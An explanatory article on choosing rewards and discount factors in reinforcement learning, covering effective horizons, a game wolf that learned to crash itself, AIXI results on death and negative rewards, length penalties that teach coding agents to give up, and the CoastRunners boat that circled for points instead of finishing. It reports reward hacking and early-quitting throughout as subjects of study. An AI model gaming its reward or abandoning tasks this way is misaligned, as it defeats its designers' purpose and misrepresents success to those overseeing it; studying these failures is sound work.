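# Choosing the rewards and discount rate of an artificial agent

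## How rewards and discounting define what an agent pursues

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using numerical scores called rewards as feedback. Researchers call the program the agent and everything it acts upon the environment. The method has produced robot controllers and programs that play Go and Atari games, and since 2022 AI companies have also used it at scale to train large language models. Before learning starts, the designer has to choose how much reward each event earns and how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. Together, these choices determine which behaviour scores highest.

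At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The designer writes the reward function, which is the rule that generates this number. The agent picks its actions according to a policy, which gives either a single action or a probability for each action in every state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy in response to the rewards it receives. For a robot in a maze, the state might be its position, the actions four directions of travel, and the reward −1 for every step until it finds the exit. For a chess program, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Rewarding captured pieces as well would be risky, because the program could then earn rewards by capturing pieces and still lose the game.

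A chess game or a trip through a maze makes a natural episode: one run of the task from start to end, after which nothing earns or costs anything. Other tasks, such as keeping a chemical reactor at the right temperature, have no natural end. In both cases the agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones weighted by a discount factor:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₖ

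Here R₀ is the reward immediately after the present action, Rₖ is the reward k steps later, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

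The reward the designer writes down, the behaviour that would maximise it and the motive a trained system ends up with are three different things. Training pushes the return up in the situations it covers, but the agent may not find the behaviour that maximises the reward, and it may not pursue the reward itself in other situations.

### Reading the discount factor

A discount factor γ such as 0.99 is hard to interpret directly, so one option is to treat it as an interest rate. If γ = 1 / (1 + rate), then 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1% per step, compounded.

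The effective horizon of an agent with discount factor γ is 1 / (1 − γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. An agent with γ = 0.99 that earns 1 per step forever therefore has a return of 100, as much as an undiscounted agent would get from 100 steps. The half-life, ln(1/2) / ln γ, is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one.

| γ | Discount rate per step | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Present value of 100 after 30 steps |
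|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 | 69 | 459 | 74.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 97.0 |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still matter. For the values in the table, roughly 35% to 37% of the total weight falls outside it. Papers also define the term differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the half-life formula, while *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it more strictly as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen small share of the weight. A share of 1% gives the fifth column. The designer also decides what counts as a step. For a robot controller that acts 50 times a second, γ = 0.99 means an effective horizon of two seconds.

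Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 now or wait 30 steps for a reward of 100, and the episode ends after either reward. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 4.2 at the moment of choice, so the optimal policy is to take the 10. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 74, so the optimal policy is to wait. The two choices are equally good when 100γ³⁰ = 10, which gives γ = 0.1^(1/30), or about 0.926. This is a discount rate of 8% per step and an effective horizon of between 13 and 14 steps. An agent will therefore wait for a reward more than twice as far away as its effective horizon if the reward is large enough.

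Only the ratio of the two rewards entered this calculation. Had they been 1 and 10, or 1,000 and 10,000, the threshold would have been the same. This holds in general: multiplying every reward by a positive constant c turns each return G into cG, which leaves the order of all policies as it was. The scale may still affect how smoothly a particular algorithm learns, but it has no bearing on which policy is best. (A negative constant would reverse the order, and adding a constant is less harmless than it looks when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.)

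Raising γ can change an agent's choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². The right branch has the higher return only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it gives the 50 little weight, and a very far-sighted agent also goes left because the later loss nearly cancels the gain. Someone who saw only that an agent went left could not tell whether it was short-sighted or far-sighted.

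### Why designers discount

One reason to discount is mathematical. Suppose a task never ends, and one policy earns 1 per step while another earns 2. Without discounting, both returns are infinite, so comparing them doesn't show that the second policy is better. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and 200. Any γ below 1 keeps the return finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

Discounting can also represent the chance that the agent stops operating before it receives later rewards. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains that if the process has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at every step for outside reasons, such as an engine failure or someone shutting the robot down, then the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted return. On this reading, γ = 0.99 means a 1% risk per step and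 an average life of 100 steps, which equals the effective horizon. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) also treats discounting as a hazard, and adds that training with a discount function makes a policy robust to the corresponding hazard. The equivalence requires the risk to stay constant whatever the agent does, so a single γ cannot represent the difference in risk between a robot driving along a cliff edge and one that stays parked.

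The remaining reason to discount is that people often prefer rewards sooner. Money received sooner can earn interest or be spent before inflation reduces its value, and a customer may want the parcel today. Here the discount rate represents a real preference of whoever the agent works for, and economists have long modelled time preference this way.

In many applications, the chosen discount factor reflects neither a real hazard nor a real preference. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor artificial because it belongs to the solution method rather than the task. They also point out a resulting mismatch, in which researchers typically train an agent on discounted reward but judge it by its total undiscounted reward per episode.

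The mismatch persists because discounting makes learning easier. Estimates of distant rewards are noisy, and a lower γ gives them less influence. For many algorithms, the error, or the amount of data needed, grows with 1 / (1 − γ). If γ is too low, however, the agent learns the best policy for the wrong objective. Every task with finitely many states and actions has a critical value of γ from which one policy remains optimal all the way up to 1, so raising γ past that value slows learning without leading to a better policy. Dewanto and Gallagher put the critical value at about 0.83 in one small navigation task, but it differs between tasks and is difficult to compute even when the environment is known exactly.

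Experiments by Samiei and colleagues illustrate the trade-off. They trained an agent to collect 40 rewards, scattered in two clusters on a grid, using ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. When the clusters were tight, the best discount factor was 0.938, which gives an effective horizon of 16 steps. When the rewards were further apart, the best was 0.969, which gives a horizon of 32 steps. The best value was also higher when each cluster contained fewer rewards. The agent did worse without discounting, even though success was measured by the number of rewards collected, so discounting probably helped by making learning easier.

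Theoretical results do not always favor the same discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result by Petrik and Scherrer that, when rewards are rare, a discount factor below the critical value is likely to improve performance, because it reduces estimation error by more than it distorts the objective. These findings are compatible because the balance between the two errors depends on the task, so the designer has little choice but to try several values.

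### Doing without a discount factor

If every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, the sum has finitely many terms and γ can be 1. One advantage of this set-up, according to Shao (2025) in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, is that it avoids exponential discounting's systematic bias towards short-term rewards. However, the best action may now depend on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds.

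Setting γ to 1 also removes any reason to hurry. A maze robot that earns +1 for getting out and 0 otherwise has the same return whether it needs 20 steps or 2,000. A designer who wants speed must either penalize time in the reward, for instance with −1 per step, or set γ below 1.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works out when γ matters for a task whose only reward comes at the end. If all episodes have the same length, discounting shrinks every policy's return by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. If an episode can stop early on success or failure, discounting favours earlier success. For example, one plan might succeed for certain after 100 steps, while another succeeds after 10 steps with probability 0.8. They score 1 and 0.8 at γ = 1, but about 0.37 and 0.72 at γ = 0.99, where the less reliable plan ranks higher. A designer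 who cares only about the probability of success should therefore use γ = 1.

For tasks that never end, an agent can instead maximize the average reward per step, which is the sum of the first T rewards divided by T, as T grows without limit. This average is finite and involves no discount factor. It is also the limit of (1 − γ) times the discounted return as γ approaches 1. For example, a constant reward of 2 per step at γ = 0.99 has a discounted return of 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is the average reward.

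The average fails to reflect anything that happens only for a while. Two policies that both settle into earning 2 per step have the same average, even if one lost 1,000 before that. If a task ends and all later rewards are zero, every policy has an average of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher deal with this by modelling the restart explicitly, so that the end of each episode leads into the start of the next.

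### Episodes, graders and language models

A language model fits the loop directly because it writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lays out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. An episode is one full response, which ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The environment does almost nothing, since the new state is just the old text with one more token attached.

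The reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the output. The simplest grader is a rule that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. When no such check exists, developers often train a separate reward model on pairs of answers in which people or AI systems have marked the better one. They may also use another language model as a judge. All of these graders are proxies, and a policy can learn to score well without doing what the developer wants.

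Usually the grader gives a single score at the end, even for long tasks in which the model calls tools, reads the results and continues. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats such an interaction as one episode in which the last token receives the whole reward and every earlier token receives zero. With γ = 1, the return is then the same at every point in the run, whether a step was decisive or pointless. *TRACE* (2026) observes that the final score supervises a long series of decisions without identifying which turns made a correct answer more likely. The widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) runs the same prompt several times, compares the scores, and makes every step in the better runs more probable, including steps that didn't help.

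Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, according to Yang and colleagues. The reason is that even a discount factor slightly below 1 would leave a reward at the end of long reasoning with almost no value at the start. With γ = 0.999 per token, a reward of 1 at the end of a 500-token answer is worth about 0.61 at the first token. At the end of a 5,000-token answer, it is worth less than 0.01.

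Even without discounting, the objective includes only rewards up to the end of the episode. Advice that causes trouble a week later therefore has the same return as advice that does not, unless the grader can recognise the difference when it scores the response.

The model also controls when it stops, so the length of the episode is part of its behaviour. Long answers take more computing time and can accumulate errors. Developers have tried to discourage them through the reward, for example by penalising excess length or giving a score of zero to answers beyond a cutoff. Yang and colleagues suggest that a γ slightly below 1 might do this more simply, and they describe the idea as largely unexplored.

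*ProCredit* (2026) provides some evidence of how discounting affects task completion. It applies γ per turn of an agent's interaction, a much coarser step than a token. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the rate of completed tasks by about 3 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10 points for one with 9 billion and 13 points for one with 35 billion. The discounted versions of the two smaller models did produce runs 9% and 20% shorter than those with GRPO. *ProCredit* calls the effect of discounting a "length tax" because an early turn earned less credit in a longer run, whether or not the task needed the extra turns. The comparison includes only one discounted value, and a factor closer to 1 might reduce task completion less. Still, the loss grew with model size, which counts against discounting as a way to keep capable agents brief without much loss in task completion.

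## A game wolf that learned to end its own game

A small computer game became popular on the Chinese internet because a wolf in it kept killing itself. The wolf was controlled by a reinforcement learning agent whose task was to catch sheep. It earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for running into a boulder, which also killed it. To make it hurry, the designers subtracted 0.1 points for every second it took to catch a sheep. The story appears in *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese.

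The designers trained the wolf for 20,000 iterations and found that it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a boulder instead, because it lost fewer points that way than by chasing sheep and failing. People online compared the wolf to overworked employees who stop trying for promotions they will never get. But the wolf could have learned this without wanting to give up, because training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns.

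Suppose a chase lasts T seconds and ends in a catch with probability p. Without discounting, its expected return is 10p − 0.1T, while crashing at once gives −1. Crashing therefore scores higher when

10p − 0.1T < −1, which means p < 0.01T − 0.1.

| Length of chase | Total time penalty | Crashing scores higher if the chance of a catch is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0% (never) |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 10% |
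| 60 seconds | 6 | 50% |
| 110 seconds | 11 | 100% |

If a chase takes 20 seconds, a wolf that catches the sheep less than one time in ten does better by crashing. If the chase takes more than 110 seconds, crashing is better even when the wolf is certain to catch the sheep.

A discount factor of 0.99 per second hardly changes the result for the 20-second chase. The sheep is now worth about 8.2 and the time penalties add up to about 1.8, so the threshold is still 10%. But with γ = 0.9, crashing is never the best choice. Even in an endless chase, the time penalties would add up to only 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so in any chase that ends they total less than the penalty for hitting the boulder. Crashing can be the best choice only if γ is high enough for the time penalties of a long failed chase to exceed the boulder penalty.

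### Too little training or the wrong rewards?

One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed the wolf's behaviour on too little training. When the designers increased the number of iterations, the wolf improved and eventually learned to catch the sheep. This explanation is consistent with the rewards, since a quick catch earns nearly +10 and a crash never earns more than −1. Hunting is therefore the optimal policy for any wolf that can learn to do it well.

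The reward values determined how good the wolf had to become at hunting before hunting scored better than crashing. If hitting a boulder had lost the wolf 3 points, crashing would have scored worse than a failed 20-second chase, so even a wolf that never caught anything would have done better to keep chasing. This matters during training because a wolf that crashes in the first few seconds gets little practice at hunting. Crashing was probably a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy is much better. The reward values created this local optimum, and the wolf got out of it after longer training.

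More training doesn't help if ending the episode badly really is optimal. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, gives a standard example. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, with a wall in one square. One exit is worth +1 and another −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.1 each. Gao describes the optimal policy for several values of the reward per step, including these:

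| Reward per step | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take a safer route to +1 |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Avoid all risk of −1, even if this means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits and stay forever |

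From the starting corner, the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. Once the penalty for each step is large enough, saving one move outweighs the two-point difference between the exits. The robot in this example already has the best policy for its rewards, so the designer can only change its behaviour by changing the rewards.

A designer can check for this kind of problem before any training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare a gamble with an outcome that the agent can always get by default. They look for the probability of success p at which the reward function rates the two equally:

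G(default) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

The wolf's default is to crash, for a reward of −1. A 20-second chase gives 8 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, so chasing and crashing have the same expected reward when the probability of success is p = 0.1, as before. The designer can then ask whether this is a sensible amount of risk.

Knox and colleagues applied the method to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, with staying parked as the default. Seven gave a higher return to a car that drove halfway to its destination and crashed than to one that never set off. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but still tolerated a great deal of risk. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for such a driver.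 (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

The obvious response, a larger penalty for crashes, can cause the wolf's problem in another form. A car that still drives badly may correctly learn that it loses less reward by staying parked, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They want designers to separate the true reward, which measures how good the outcomes are, from temporary rewards that help the agent learn. In the wolf game, the designers could have left out the time penalty until the wolf could hunt.

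Trial and error does not reliably separate the two. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. Rewards chosen this way may suit only one algorithm and one length of training. A designer who judged the wolf's rewards after 20,000 iterations would have reached a different conclusion from one who waited longer.

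### Length penalties for coding and research agents

The same problem appears in language-model agents. A coding agent may take a hundred turns to read a bug report, explore the code, edit files and submit a fix. If the developer penalises length, the agent can learn to give up early, just as the wolf learned to hit the boulder to escape its time penalty.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk when training versions of the Qwen3.5 model with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each attempt can use up to 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and it earns 1 if the fix passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. If the developer also subtracts a penalty that grows with the share of the budget used, an attempt that breaks off after two turns loses almost nothing, so it can score better than one that tries for all 100 turns and fails.

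Like GRPO, the training method compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the average reward of a group of eight from each attempt's reward. If all eight fail and there is no length penalty, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Now suppose the penalty for using the full budget is 0.2, seven attempts use all of it, and one stops after 2% of it. The seven score −0.2 and the one that stops early scores −0.004. That is about 0.17 above the average, so training makes quitting more likely. As with the wolf, the risk of learning to quit is greatest when success is unlikely.

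Liu and colleagues deal with this by treating two kinds of failure differently:

- An invalid ending scores −1. Examples are a malformed tool call, a submission without the exact required command, and a response that breaks off in the middle.
- An attempt that runs out of turns, tokens or time keeps its test score, which is normally 0. They consider this a real attempt and do not want to discourage exploration.

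In the example, a quitter with an invalid ending would now be 0.7 below the average, and each of the seven long failures would be 0.1 above it. This closes only part of the loophole, because a model could still submit a useless fix in the correct format on its second turn. It would score 0 on the tests, and under a length penalty its reward would again be higher than that of the 100-turn failure. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their main run by using no length penalty.

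They had evidence for that choice from earlier training runs, which they evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The average success rate across checkpoints was 51.9% without a length penalty, 45.4% with a penalty on input and turns, and 42.6% with a penalty on output as well. The penalties initially seemed to help, with success peaking at 60.0% after 250 updates. By update 350 it had fallen to 20.3%, and with output also penalised it reached 8.4% by update 500. These runs gave invalid endings 0 rather than −1, so they did less to discourage quitting. The success rates alone do not show that quitting caused the collapse.

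*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) found a similar but smaller problem in an agent that searches for information. A length penalty reduced the average number of turns from 5.41 to 4.66, but the success rate fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. One version of the paper's own method, which uses distillation (training a model to match a teacher's outputs), reduced the average to 4.93 turns without lowering the success rate, which was 29.6%.

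Another option is to penalise length only when the agent succeeds. In *FrogNano* (2026), a successful coding attempt earns the full reward of 1 if it uses no more than N tokens. If it uses n tokens and n is larger than N, it earns

1 − α ln(n/N),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. An attempt that solves the task but hits a limit on length or time earns 0.5. Failures pay no length penalty, so giving up quickly brings no advantage over failing slowly. Liu and colleagues report that FrogNano reached 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.0% for their own model, which started from the same base model and trained without a length penalty. The two training methods differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that a length penalty need not ruin training if it leaves failures alone.

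When the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end, discounting also has no effect on the value of a failure. It makes a late success worth less, but a discounted 0 is still 0, so a quick failure never scores better than a slow one.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *Long-MDR* with a research agent that searches the web and examines images over as many as 75 turns. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. The agent loses 0.10 for each of several unwanted behaviours, such as repeating a search or stopping without success after fewer than three tool calls, and can earn a bonus of 0.10 for a fully correct answer. If it ever calls more than one tool in the same round, its whole reward becomes 0.

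On its own, this rule could reward agents for breaking it. An agent that followed the rule, gave a wrong answer and incurred three penalties would score −0.3, while an agent that broke the rule would score 0. Tai and colleagues therefore raise any negative score for a valid attempt to 0. As a side effect, the penalty for giving up early disappears when the answer is completely wrong, since such an answer scores 0 whether the agent stops after two tool calls or after 75 turns. The penalty can only matter when the answer earns partial credit.

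### Why death counts as zero

After the wolf hits the boulder, it gets no more time penalties, and its reward is effectively zero. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study the consequences of such a reward for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove general results.

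The probabilities in AIXI's model of the world can add up to less than 1. After some action, the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to one observation, 0.3 to another, and 0 to all others. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

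Their Theorem 5 says that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. In the equivalent version, the missing 0.2 becomes a 0.2 probability of entering this death state. The expected return adds up, for every future step, each possible reward times its probability and its discount weight. The terms where the agent is still alive are the same as before, and the new terms where it has died add nothing because their reward is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both versions, and the agent behaves as if death were worth 0 even though nobody chose that number.

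The next two theorems concern AIμ, a simpler agent that already knows the true environment. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- If rewards are never negative, that action must have a positive value. The agent therefore avoids certain immediate death (Theorem 7).
- If all rewards are negative, any action that might keep the agent alive for another step has a negative value. Certain death is worth 0, which is better, so the agent seeks it whenever it can (Theorem 8).

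Theorem 7 applies only to certain death. An agent with positive rewards may still risk its life if the possible gain is large enough.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn 0.5 per step forever, earn 0.7 per step forever, or die at once. A steady reward has a total discounted value of 100 times the reward per step. The table shows what happens if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward.

| Choice | Original return | 1 less per step, death still 0 | 1 less per step, death state included |
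|---|---|---|---|
| Live with 0.7 per step | +70 | −30 | −30 |
| Live with 0.5 per step | +50 | −50 | −50 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 | −100 |

In the middle column, the better life is still 20 points ahead of the worse one, but death is now the best choice instead of the worst. In the last column, the designer has also subtracted 1 from every step in the death state. All three returns are now 100 lower than at first, so they are back in their original order.

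More generally, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return of an episode with N steps by

c(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ),

or by cN if γ = 1. If every episode has the same length, every return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. The same is true if episodes never end, in which case every return changes by c / (1 − γ). If the agent can affect when an episode ends, the constant works as a bonus or penalty for staying alive.

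AIXI does not know the true environment, so it can underestimate its risk of death. Suppose it initially considers two worlds equally likely, identical except that one is safe and the other has a 10% risk of death at every step. Each time AIXI survives, the odds in favour of the dangerous world fall by a tenth. After surviving 20 steps, it gives that world a probability of only about 11%, even if it is the real one. It can't learn from its own death, so its experience includes only survival. Martin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, its estimate of the risk from the actions it actually takes approaches zero. It may still believe that other actions are deadly. If it never jumps off a cliff, for instance, it never gets evidence that jumping is safe.

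Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety measure, because an agent might destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They caution that an agent trying to destroy itself could also be dangerous, and that agents people can build may behave differently from these idealised ones.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability can be interpreted as complete ignorance about what happens next just as naturally as death. The mathematics of AIXI therefore does not settle whether an unfinished history should count as death. The problem with negative rewards remains in ordinary reinforcement learning, where episodes actually end and the agent earns nothing afterwards.

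### Fixing the value of the end

Episodes for simulated robots often end early, for example when the robot falls over. This usually speeds up training, but *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that combining early endings with negative rewards is dangerous, because the robot may do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. The paper says earlier research did not emphasise this enough. It describes two remedies, a penalty for ending the episode and an "alive bonus" for every step before the end.

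How large the boulder penalty must be depends partly on the discount factor. If an agent loses 0.1 per second and γ = 0.99 per second, an endless chase has a total discounted penalty of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. With a boulder penalty of 10, crashing would therefore never have been better for the wolf than continuing the chase. Without discounting, no fixed penalty is large enough for chases of every length. An alive bonus of 0.1 per second would cancel the time penalty, but it would remove the reason to hurry.

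Adding hints to the reward can also cause problems. A common method, potential-based shaping, assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these additions is γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If different last states have different potentials, the hints can change which policy is best. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the originally optimal policy is sure to remain optimal if episodes never end or always end in a state with zero potential. But if the final potential is always zero, all attempts that fail to reach the goal receive the same return, so the agent cannot tell from its return whether it came close.

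A designer who uses a learned reward model may not know whether its rewards are positive or negative. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines methods that learn from people's choices between examples of behaviour. Adding an arbitrary constant to the learned function can leave its fit to those choices unchanged. But if researchers then use the function as a reward in tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable. The paper's solution is to follow each finished task with an endless series of steps that earn 0, and to include these steps when learning the reward.

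In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found a similar problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In the methods they studied, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One popular reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. Another, log D, is always negative, so the agent gains by ending it.

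They illustrate the positive case with an expert who reaches a goal in two steps. The first step earns about 0.30 and the step into the goal about 0.48. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert exactly gives a return of about 0.77. But the agent can take the first step, go back for a reward of about 0, take the first step again and then enter the goal. This detour gives a return of about 1.06, so the agent scores higher by imitating the expert less closely.

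Allowing both positive and negative rewards does not fully solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most of the rewards are negative. Like the wolf, the agent can then earn more total reward by ending the episode early than by continuing. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents commonly did this instead of learning to imitate the expert.

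These biases can be hard to notice because they sometimes help. An always-positive reward may work well for a robot that should stay upright, even if the robot has learned little from the expert. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes a pair of test tasks that are identical except for their rewards. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending episodes early will do well in the negative task and badly in the positive one, while an algorithm biased toward prolonging them will do the opposite.

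Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the end, just as it does for any other state. Finishing can then earn a high reward if the expert finishes quickly, or a low one if the expert keeps going. In principle, an end state with reward r per step adds γr / (1 − γ) to the last reward of the episode. They found training much less stable when they used this formula directly, so they had the agent learn the value of the end state step by step.

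## A racing boat that never finished

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to steer a boat in the computer game CoastRunners, and the agent scored best by never finishing the race. Most people who play the game try to complete the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress along the course.

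Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the experiment in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent's reward was the game score, which was standard practice at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. Because circling had a higher return than finishing, more training could only make the boat better at circling, whereas more training eventually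 turned the wolf into a hunter because hunting had the higher return.

The game score was a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A proxy often works well at first. A boat learning to steer hits more targets as it gets further along the course, so score and progress rise together. But training compares policies by score alone, so once it reaches a policy that scores more by making less progress, it reinforces that policy. The circling doesn't show what the boat had learned to pursue, because a policy that aims for points and one that just steers towards the nearest target could look the same in the lagoon.

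*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a mathematical reason to expect such cases. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. If the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Training may not find the harmful change, however. If the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

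*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a miniature version of the boat race. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the clockwise direction. It earns as much by stepping on and off a single arrow tile as by sailing around the track. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on this reward alone discovers how to step on and off one tile. Since the reward does not favour either behaviour, the agent probably learns this one because a cycle of two moves is easier to learn than a full lap. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same race to test language models.

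### Why a patient agent prefers the loop

A boat can collect the reward for finishing only once, but it can keep earning points by circling for ever. The discount factor, γ, determines which is worth more. In an invented race, the boat can earn 3 points every 10 steps by circling, or 50 points at step 30 by finishing, which ends the race. Circling for ever has a return of 3γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰), and finishing has a return of 50γ³⁰.

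| γ | Return from circling | Return from finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.06 | Circle |
| 0.99 | 28 | 37 | Finish |
| 0.999 | 298 | 49 | Circle |
| 0.9999 | 2,998 | 50 | Circle |

Finishing is better only if γ is between about 0.884 and 0.993. The boat circles below that range because the first 3 points arrive sooner than the 50, and above it because the hundreds of later circles count for enough to outweigh finishing. Circling a few times and then finishing has no advantage, because after each circle the boat faces the same choice as before.

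A known time limit changes the best plan. With γ = 1 and 1,000 steps, the boat should circle 97 times and use the last 30 steps to finish, for a total of 341 points. For most of the race, an agent following this plan would appear to ignore the finish.

The designer could try a larger prize for finishing. It would have to exceed about 307 points at γ = 0.999 and about 3,007 at γ = 0.9999. Without discounting or a time limit, no prize would be large enough.

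The same rewards can also lead to different behaviour in a different environment. *AI Finds A Way* asks whether the boat would still have gone in circles if the game's designers had placed the targets slightly differently or left out the lagoon. In the invented race, if the targets took 100 steps to reappear instead of 10, circling at γ = 0.999 would be worth only about 28, less than finishing. A designer therefore can't judge a reward function without knowing how often the agent can collect each reward.

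Rewarding each target only once would also remove the endless loop, but the boat might still make a detour. At γ = 0.999, circling once and then finishing is worth 51 points, compared with 49 for finishing directly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, makes the same distinction. One-time bonuses can't accumulate but may still change which route is best, while bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

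### Learning the goal from people

Besides more careful reward design, Clark and Amodei suggested three ways to avoid the problem. An agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could also evaluate the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought even a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function that prioritizes finishing.

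They also warned that the inferred reward could be wrong. In many racing games, driving off the road carries only a small penalty, so an agent might conclude that it also matters little where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it might also assign high rewards to strange situations that serve no sensible goal. A badly designed imitation reward can also encourage detours, as with the two-step expert in the previous section.

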